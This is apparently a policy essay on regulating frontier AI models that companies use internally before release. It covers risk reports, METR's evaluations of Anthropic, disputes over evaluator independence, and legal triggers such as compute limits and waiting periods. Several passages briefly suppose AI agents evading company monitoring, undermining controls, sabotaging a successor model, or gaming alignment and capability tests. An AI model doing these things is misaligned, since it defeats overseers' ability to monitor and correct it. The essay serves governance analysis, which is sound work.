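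Under the IAPS standard, a developer writes a report whenever it starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. In the report, the developer describes the safeguards and remaining risks and argues that the model is safe enough to use. IAPS divides the danger into three risk factors and two sources of threat, one of which is insiders who misuse the model. Serious harm requires all three factors and at least one of the threats, so the developer reports indicators for each combination. It can usually limit the report to its most capable or most dangerous internal model. It should share the indicators about insiders mainly with regulators, in confidence, presumably because this information could help a dishonest employee.

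A report due at the start of internal use would reach officials sooner than a quarterly summary might. It would also require the company to justify its decision, which would give readers an argument they could dispute. The standard would help less with a system that changes a little every day, because the company still decides when a model has become "substantially" more capable.

The summaries that California receives are confidential, although officials may pass them to the legislature, the governor or the federal government. The public has to rely on what companies choose to publish. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, covers much of what IAPS asks for. It assesses Mythos 5, which only partners could use, and Model 2, which only staff could use. It also describes Anthropic's review before internal deployment, how the company monitors internal use, and the limits of that monitoring.

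According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic also wrote in the report that it used its most capable models extensively for internal research and engineering, and that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into its production software.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz writes that he was at first sceptical of such reports but came to value them because Anthropic revealed alarming things that it didn't have to disclose. His view assumes that Anthropic did not leave out the worst, which readers of the public version cannot check.

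### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR, the nonprofit that estimated how much faster Anthropic's research had become, has also reviewed several of the company's risk reports. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on automated research. It agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish this. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone. It agreed because later tests, and the lack of public reports of the model automating any key field, suggested that the model wasn't capable enough.

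METR reviewed two sections of the August report under different terms. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the document. Anthropic could remove any part of their review or stop METR from publishing it, but it did neither, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions.

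METR had much better access for its 5 November review of the section on automated research. Anthropic gave it a private version of the report and extensive other unpublished data. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether any finding depended heavily on the missing material. METR concluded that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but that the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

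Anthropic's private report was less reassuring than the public version. According to Brinsa, Anthropic had told the public that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, while its private central estimate was a factor just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

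The difference matters because Anthropic's policy treats a doubling as a threshold. Cotra explains that the company counts progress as dramatically accelerated when its models are improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. A reader of the public version would have believed Anthropic's acceleration was below a factor of two, when the company itself was unsure.

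METR worked from records and interviews, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, so it could check Anthropic's reasoning and data but did not independently test what the models could do.

Readers of METR's companion assessment of research speed saw much less of the evidence than METR did. According to METR, Anthropic said it redacted confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR responded by listing which important evidence it could discuss and which it could not. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Much of the hidden evidence could support more than one interpretation, so another expert with the same access might have reached a different conclusion.

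### The dispute over METR's independence

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators lasting access like an employee's, and compared them with the supervisors that governments place inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) rejected the comparison because a bank supervisor works for the government and has legal powers, while Anthropic can remove the evaluator METR whenever it likes.

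Gyges also argues that METR is too close to the company and too small. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR takes no cash from AI companies for its work but accepts free use of their models, which Gyges regards as a form of payment. Gyges traces some of METR's funding, through a programme at the RAND Corporation, to a grantmaker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic, but cannot prove that anyone intended the money to reach METR. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that other critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a charitable movement long concerned with AI risk.

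METR's published work is evidence against the charge that it merely approves what Anthropic writes. METR called the evidence in the February report inadequate and said in November that a threshold might already have been crossed. The objection about size is harder to answer. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have been working in Anthropic's offices. According to Bot Mutiny, the assessment of research speed took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. A team that small can investigate a few questions in depth but cannot watch how thousands of employees use a model.

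*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), published nine days after Gyges's post but not in reply to it, addresses the same question of trust and takes a different view of what evaluators should do. Cotra works at METR but was giving a personal opinion. The essay argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are still too vague for anyone to verify like a set of accounts, so evaluators should investigate the main questions as scientists and publish as much of their evidence as they can. Other scientists could then tell which evaluators were competent, and companies would find it harder to get away with hiring friendly ones.

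Cotra's example is METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach. METR did not publish its prompts or code, but Cotra thinks a careful reader could interpret the findings about as well as someone at METR. The November assessment of Anthropic fell well short of that standard because of the company's redactions. Publishing evidence can address doubts about an evaluator's independence only if the company permits publication, and it does not give the evaluator authority.

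*Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (AI Evaluator Forum, 2026), an open letter signed by more than 100 people, proposes stricter terms. It calls for evaluators to have full editorial control, no significant other business with the company, and no reward that depends on their findings. It also calls for companies to admit several organisations with different expertise and let them publish their disagreements. METR appears to meet the condition on editorial control, since it decided its own methods and conclusions.

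Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture. It defends keeping some information private, because details of training or computing power could help competitors or people with harmful aims. Both concerns are reasonable, but they apply most strongly to the facts that would show how quickly an internal model is speeding up research.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

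Staff who talk to evaluators can point them to problems that the official records don't make obvious. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 raised the question of how freely staff can do this. According to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), The Wall Street Journal first reported on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, who had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

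Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, three safety researchers fired by OpenAI, published a letter on 8 October denying misconduct. Kelvin Chan (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, that Korbak said OpenAI had cited how he communicated with METR as the reason for firing him. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face breach, and Korbak said that talking to METR was part of the job. According to the letter, Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure AI systems can still be monitored, and had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

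OpenAI replied the next day that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company called the violations a breach of trust and said the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. It gave no further details.

Both accounts could be partly true. An employee can have permission to talk to an evaluator and still send it something the company has forbidden, and a company can enforce a confidentiality rule more strictly against people it finds troublesome. Outsiders cannot tell which happened without seeing the messages and the policy.

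The dismissals could reduce what evaluators learn even if OpenAI is right. The three researchers wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak and work as they used to. An employee who doesn't know exactly what Korbak did wrong may decide to tell METR as little as possible. California's internal reporting channel would offer limited help, because it lets employees raise concerns with their own company, not with an outside evaluator.

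On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Apollo will send six people for four months to examine, among other things, whether models have tried to undermine the company's controls during internal use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but notes that OpenAI is giving them access only for agreed projects. In September, Sam Altman had promised the kind of access an employee has.

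Apollo's terms also let it publish what an OpenAI employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. OpenAI can ask for redactions to protect confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. These terms are fairly good for reporting what documents and tests show, but weaker for reporting problems that an employee has seen and nobody has written down.

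### How much is still hidden

Outsiders can now see considerably more of Anthropic's internal model use than they could through legally required disclosures alone. The public knows that Model 2 exists, roughly how it compares with Mythos and what staff do with it. There is also an outside estimate of how much faster the company's research has become. Anthropic had already published much of this information. Mowshowitz notes that one of its system cards had put the acceleration at about 1.7, and that adding more recent internal models raised the estimate to about 1.9. That increase is small compared with METR's margin of error.

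Outsiders still learn about internal models late. A system card usually appears on the day of release, but METR published its finding about Anthropic's models as of 15 July just over 16 weeks after that date. If Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, the delay was equivalent to more than seven months of progress at the old pace. Officials relying on METR's review would have been judging models that Anthropic had probably already surpassed.

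Outsiders also know much more about some companies than others. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered agents inside Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI, but it was a pilot that covered a single month. Except where it noted otherwise, no company had redacted anything important to the report's conclusions. METR's later and deeper work at Anthropic was much more heavily redacted, which suggests that companies most want to keep information about research speed private.

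Most of this openness is voluntary, so it is a poor guide to how a company trying to avoid regulation would behave. Anthropic and OpenAI invited evaluators in after promising to do so and while under intense public scrutiny. A developer that kept a model internal to escape legal duties would have little reason to invite METR, publish a risk report or tell anyone the model existed.

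## Rules that do not wait for release

Suppose a developer finishes training a frontier model, A, and starts using it on 1 January. By 30 June, its researchers and thousands of agents running on A have built a better model, B. The company releases neither. Under California's law, a large developer would have to review A before using it extensively and send the state confidential risk summaries, but it would not have to publish a report on either model. EU law might not apply at all.

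A law could impose duties at a point other than release, and AI safety groups are no longer the only ones proposing this. *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Toh, 2026), written for the Brennan Center for Justice, argues that safeguards must address risky non-public uses of advanced models as well as public releases.

### A comparison with drug trials

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) points out that testing before sale suits cars and toys, whose main danger is to the buyer. Such testing suits hazardous work less well. Stix and colleagues looked at seven fields of hazardous work: biological agents, new chemicals, new pesticides, nuclear reactor research, experimental aircraft, drugs and medical devices. They concentrated on the first three, where harm is most like harm from AI in that it can spread quickly, widely and irreversibly. Across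 these fields they repeatedly found risk assessments under some form of oversight, and duties to share safety-critical information with selected recipients.

A company testing a drug must give the US Food and Drug Administration detailed trial protocols and results before and during testing, as Kwon and Casper note. If AI law followed this pattern, the developer would file a plan for A before 1 January, listing who would use A, for which tasks, which of the company's systems its agents could reach, and what result would stop the work. The developer would then send reports as the work went on. If the agents started evading the company's monitoring in February, the regulator would learn of it while B was still in development. The regulator would know about A even though the company never sold it, just as drug regulators know about drugs that fail in trials.

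The comparison with drug trials is weaker in two ways. A trial begins with a first dose, but A may move gradually from testing into real work. The drug also stays the same throughout the trial, while the company can retrain A every week. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) add in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that drug development is slow and changes little from year to year. They think banks are a better comparison, because a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe product risky overnight. A plan for A would therefore have to describe a range of permitted uses, and the company would have to amend it often.

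Stix and colleagues recommend something close to such a plan. The company would write a system card before internal use and share it with cleared staff and relevant government agencies. They address the recommendation to companies, so it is voluntary as it stands.

### Triggers based on what a model does

One of several options Kwon and Casper set out for legislators is to start the duty when a model does important work that the company relies on, gains access to sensitive infrastructure, or runs with reduced safeguards. The company could not avoid the duty by calling the work research. If A's agents could edit training code on 1 January, the duty would begin that day.

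The duty would determine what the regulator then learned, because a trigger only sets the date. Kwon and Casper discuss adding test data and methods to the confidential summaries that California already receives, which would let officials check the company's account of A against its test results. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes a lighter duty. Its framework would make companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models, according to *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026). A regulator would at least find out that the company was using A to build B.

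It is hard to define which work counts as self-improvement. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks whether using a coding agent to improve a training pipeline would count, and whether the answer would change if the agent also ran experiments and picked the best results. Lorica, who is generally cautious about new regulation, raises this as an objection to proposals to ban self-improvement. The problem matters less for a disclosure rule, because an overly broad definition would mostly create extra paperwork for companies, whereas in a ban it would stop useful research.

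Officials would largely have to rely on the company's own reports about A's functions. They could require the company to keep logs of permissions, changes and test results, and could inspect those logs from time to time, but they would need staff who understood them. A company could also arrange its work to stay just outside the definition. If engineers had to approve each change that A proposed, the company could argue that A had no access to the training code, even if the engineers approved hundreds of changes an hour without reading them.

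Kwon and Casper also mention triggers based on dangerous abilities, such as sophisticated deception in tests, but warn that companies might train models to pass those tests. Ball and Ramakrishnan see a worse problem in that developers have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding one brings legal duties. Since the public depends heavily on developers' own research into these dangers, such a rule could leave everyone knowing less about them. A trigger based on permissions would avoid this problem, because a company has to set permissions whether or not it tests the model.

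The main objection to function-based triggers is the burden on ordinary research. Kwon and Casper accept that a badly drawn line could hinder legitimate research and discourage useful experiments. Limiting the rule to frontier models would spare universities and most companies, but not frontier developers. Their researchers try many variants of a model, and filing separately for each would slow their work, including safety experiments. One filing could instead cover a family of variants with the same permissions.

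### Triggers based on computing power

Kwon and Casper's mechanical alternative is a limit on the total computation a company can use to run a model before it has to comply. With a hypothetical limit of 3 × 10²⁵ operations and hypothetical use of 10²⁴ a day to run A, the company would reach the limit after 30 days, at the end of January. The limit also restricts how much a company can use a valuable model before meeting any security requirements that come with the duty.

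This is easier to check than a model's function because data centres keep records of what their chips do. An auditor would still have to distinguish A's computation from that of other models on the same chips.

The company could get round the limit by distilling A into a smaller model that needs a tenth of the computation for the same work. At 10²³ operations a day, the smaller model would take 300 days to reach the limit, and the company would finish B long before that. Legislators could count the computation of A and everything derived from it together, but officials would then have to decide which models derive from which. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise similar puzzles about thresholds for training. If a covered model discovers a much more efficient design, for example, the company might train its successor below the threshold. B could then be more capable than A but fall outside the definition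 of a frontier model.

Computation is also only a rough measure of risk, as Kwon and Casper concede, because a popular chat assistant may use more of it than a few agents with sensitive permissions. The limit would work better as a backstop. A company that disputed whether A's work was important enough to report on 1 January would still have to report it by the end of the month.

### Assessing the best models every quarter

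Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and used to sit on OpenAI's board, wants release to stop being the main safety checkpoint. Toner told Axios that companies have strong commercial reasons to launch fast, so any step required before a launch could easily be rushed. Toner proposes instead assessing the most capable models inside each company regularly, perhaps every quarter.

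If the assessments fell on the last day of each quarter, assessors would first see A on 31 March, after it had spent three months working on B. On 30 June they would see both models. They would learn what each could do and how staff were using A, whether or not the company planned to launch either model. However, three months is a long gap between assessments when the company's research has doubled in speed.

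To avoid scrutiny, a company could start using a new model just after an assessment or leave its best model off the list. Assessors could compare the list with records of computing use, or ask researchers which model they used that morning. Unannounced visits would make it harder to time a model's first use around assessments, but would cause more disruption.

It is less clear what the assessors should measure. Cotra argues that there are no settled methods for telling whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control, and that a model may score well on alignment benchmarks only because it learned in training to do well on them. An assessor could therefore judge A's capabilities more confidently than its safety, but the regulator would still learn more than it would under a rule triggered by release.

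Assessors would also see the model that the company most wants to keep secret. Kwon and Casper accept that companies have legitimate trade secrets and that protecting them would take secure facilities, expert staff and careful procedures, but they say regulators in banking, nuclear power and pharmaceuticals already do this. Every extra agency or auditor with a copy of the results makes a leak more likely, which is an argument for one well-guarded assessor instead of a separate one for each state.

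### Duties attached to the company

In a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating the developer as a whole. Their illustrative wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They leave the amount open.

Such a law would almost certainly have applied to the developer in the example before it finished A. The developer might have to report regularly on whether it had found major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in any model it was training, storing or using. Between reports, it might also have to disclose any major decision likely to bring a large gain in capability or a serious risk. Setting A to work on B would be such a decision, so the regulator should hear of it around 1 January. Nobody would have to decide whether B was a new model or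 an improved version of A.

A spending test also fits this problem better than California's revenue test, because a laboratory that sells nothing still has to spend heavily to train its models.

A developer might divide its spending among several companies so that none exceeded $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators have long dealt with this tactic. Banking regulators, for instance, treat companies under common control as one. A sudden split would also be obvious, because by their count only five to ten companies in the United States work at the frontier.

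Moving the work abroad is harder for regulators to deal with. A common-control test could attribute a foreign subsidiary's spending to its American parent, but American officials could not easily inspect the subsidiary's data centre. Companies could move work between states even more easily, and New York's law applies only to models that a company develops, deploys or operates there, which is a reason to favour a federal rule.

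The company would also decide which of its decisions were "major". If it expanded A's role a little each week, it could say that it had never made a major decision. The regular reports would partly address this, since the company would have to describe A's capabilities in the next report anyway.

Ball and Ramakrishnan are more worried that the rule would cover too few developers. If a cheap model well behind the frontier could help someone make a biological weapon, a spending threshold would miss its developer. They admit they have no very good answer to this, but think the largest developers would need special rules even then. The objection matters little for the use of the rule discussed here, because a developer with a weak model has much less to gain from keeping it for research.

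Any of these duties needs a penalty that works on a company with nothing for sale. Kwon and Casper list fines scaled to revenue, a ban on releases until the company complies internally, and personal liability for executives who knowingly misrepresent what an internal system can do or how staff use it. The first two would have little effect on a company that had no revenue and planned no releases. Personal liability would affect its executives if the misrepresentation were discovered, and Kwon and Casper think officials may have to rely on whistleblowers to discover it.

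### Waiting periods before AI research

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation on risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improvement, and the pace of the frontier. One of the ideas is a waiting period after training, during which a company may not use a new model to help develop a more capable one. *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel, 2026) says the period would last 60 to 90 days at first and could become much longer. In the example, A could start work on B on 2 March with a 60-day wait, or on 1 April with a 90-day wait.

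Amodei runs Anthropic, so people have questioned his motive. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits on frontier* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser, called the plan regulatory capture, meaning that a company shapes the rules to suit itself. The charge is more plausible for audits and evaluators, which a large company can afford more easily than a small one. A waiting period most hurts whichever company has the best new model, which is often Anthropic.

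*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) sets out a detailed version. The developer would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a model's exact weights. The developer could then use that version only for safety testing for a fixed number of days, starting at 10 and perhaps rising to 90. With a 10-day wait, A could begin work on 11 January. The rule would cover a family of models once any version was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. In an emergency, the auditor could let the developer use one named version early, for example to counter a model that was already causing damage.

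The hash protects trade secrets well, because the auditor never has to hold a model's weights to check later that it is the one the company filed. It also works for models that change constantly. A company that filed a new version every day could keep working, but always with a version at least 10 days old. The auditor can't use the hash to tell whether staff are also using a model the company never filed.

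Training could continue during the wait. The post rejects a rule that would stop it, partly because developers would set aside fewer versions for testing, and partly because new methods would accumulate while training was paused. The AI Futures Project has suggested a much stricter rule: only models trained at least nine months earlier could assist AI research. That would have kept A from assisting with B until 1 October.

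Safety testing is the obvious loophole. A team that tests whether A can write training code will end up with some training code, and the company may be tempted to use it.

A waiting period also guarantees time for tests, but not that the results will be good. Lorica finds evaluating internal models before they build successors more practical than a ban, but asks who would set the criteria and who would decide whether a model was safe enough. A simple waiting period avoids both questions, but the developer could get alarming test results and still put A to work on day 11, unless another rule stopped it.

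### Release before research

Brinton would let companies use only publicly released models for internal research and development. Patel combines this with the waiting period, so no model could help build its successor until the public had been using it for at least 90 days. *Beware delaying public deployment* suggests a similar order of release before internal use in a footnote, at least for models that can nearly or fully automate AI research. All three proposals are meant to keep the gap between internal and public models small.

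The developer in the example would break these rules on its first day of research. To comply with Patel's version, it could release A on 1 January, start the research on 1 April and finish B at the end of September instead of June. The regulator would learn about A from the system card and customers, as everyone else would.

An inspector would need little technical judgement, since any use of an unreleased model on research code would be a violation. But the inspector would have to get into the building, because a company that used A in secret would look the same from outside as one that obeyed.

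Patel rejects the objection that the rule would force companies to publish dangerous models, arguing that a company could take the time it needed to build filters and monitoring, and would not have to release a model it never used for research. It could also release a filtered version, so that it could use Mythos for research as long as Fable was on public sale. Patel also argues that monitoring too weak to catch a model helping a customer build a biological weapon is too weak to catch a model sabotaging its own successor. On this view, the problems a company must solve for release are a subset of those it must solve before letting the model do AI research.

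That overstates the overlap. A perfectly obedient model might be safe among vetted researchers but dangerous when used by a stranger who wants a weapon. Another model might refuse every harmful request from customers and still pursue its own goals in the laboratory. Patel is right that weak monitoring should worry the company in both places, but a successful release would not show that A was fit to build B.

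The rule would also make research conditional on release. A company in a race would fall behind its competitors each day it spent improving its filters, so it would have more reason than now to release A too early. To prevent this, legislators would have to set a minimum standard for release that is hard to rush.

Companies could comply in name only. They might offer A at an absurdly high price, allow each customer a few questions a day, or sell a version so weakened that it revealed little about the original. Patel would also let public versions refuse to help with frontier AI research, to keep the model from helping foreign competitors. That is sensible, but customers could then test everything about A except the ability that matters most inside the company, so outside evaluators would need the full version.

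*Could internal model transparency tame the AI race* raises the same concerns about price and weakened versions, but its proposal carries less risk of public misuse. A company that used a model internally would have to serve it to researchers at other AI developers, and perhaps to trusted evaluators. The developer would have to give its rivals access to A from 1 January. In California, this would probably count as deployment to a third party, so the public report would also be due. The rule would also weaken the main reason for withholding, because rivals would already have A. According to the essay, though, slower companies would catch up and overall progress would probably speed up in the short term. If the law covered only American companies, Chinese developers could carry on as before.

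### Lighter duties at release

The opposite remedy is to add no rules for internal use and reduce the regulatory burden on release. *Beware delaying public deployment* comes closest to this view because it is wary of duties that delay release, though its author is far from confident that such duties do more harm than good.

In the example, lighter duties would make a difference only if they led the company to release A. Easing a slow licence is more likely to do that than trimming a disclosure rule. If the company withheld A to keep a research tool from its rivals, the regulator would still learn nothing about either model, and the lighter duties would mean it learned less about every model that companies did release.

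Another concern in the essay is that making companies liable for serious harm would delay releases without affecting internal use, because internal use does no direct harm. Toner, by contrast, considers both liability and outside audits necessary. The Hugging Face breach, which became public after the essay appeared, suggests that liability could apply to internal models in some cases.

Legislators can also reduce the extra cost of release without dropping any requirement. If the developer had to write a full risk report when it started using A internally, and only update it at release, withholding A would save at most the cost of the update. The regulator would get the same information months earlier, but the developer would also have to pay for reports on models it never sold.

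### The six-month example under each rule

The table assumes the developer obeys each rule, except for the release-before-research rule, where it shows what the rule would forbid. The computing limit and quarterly dates are the invented ones used above.

| Rule | When it first applies to A | What the regulator learns | Likely way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger based on function | 1 January, if A can edit training code | What A does and can reach; test results if the law requires them | Nominal human approval of A's work |
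| Limit on computation | About 30 January | That A exists and how heavily staff use it | A smaller, distilled model |
| Quarterly assessment | 31 March | What A can do; on 30 June, what B can do | Starting just after an assessment |
| Duties on the company | Before 1 January | New capabilities found in training; the decision to use A on B | Many small decisions; work abroad |
| Waiting period with a filed hash | 1 January, with research from 11 January to 1 April | That A exists and when the company may use it | Research described as safety testing |
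| Release before research | 1 January, when the research becomes illegal | What the public learns, if the company releases A | A token or heavily weakened release |
| Lighter duties at release | Never, unless the company releases A | Nothing | None needed |

A legislature could combine several of these rules. A spending threshold would determine which companies had to comply. The regulator would learn about A in January from the notice required before AI research, and would use the March assessment to check whether the notice was accurate. Only a handful of American companies would meet the threshold, so the burden on other research would be small. It would be harder to find enough experts who could understand the reports and did not already work for the companies that wrote them.
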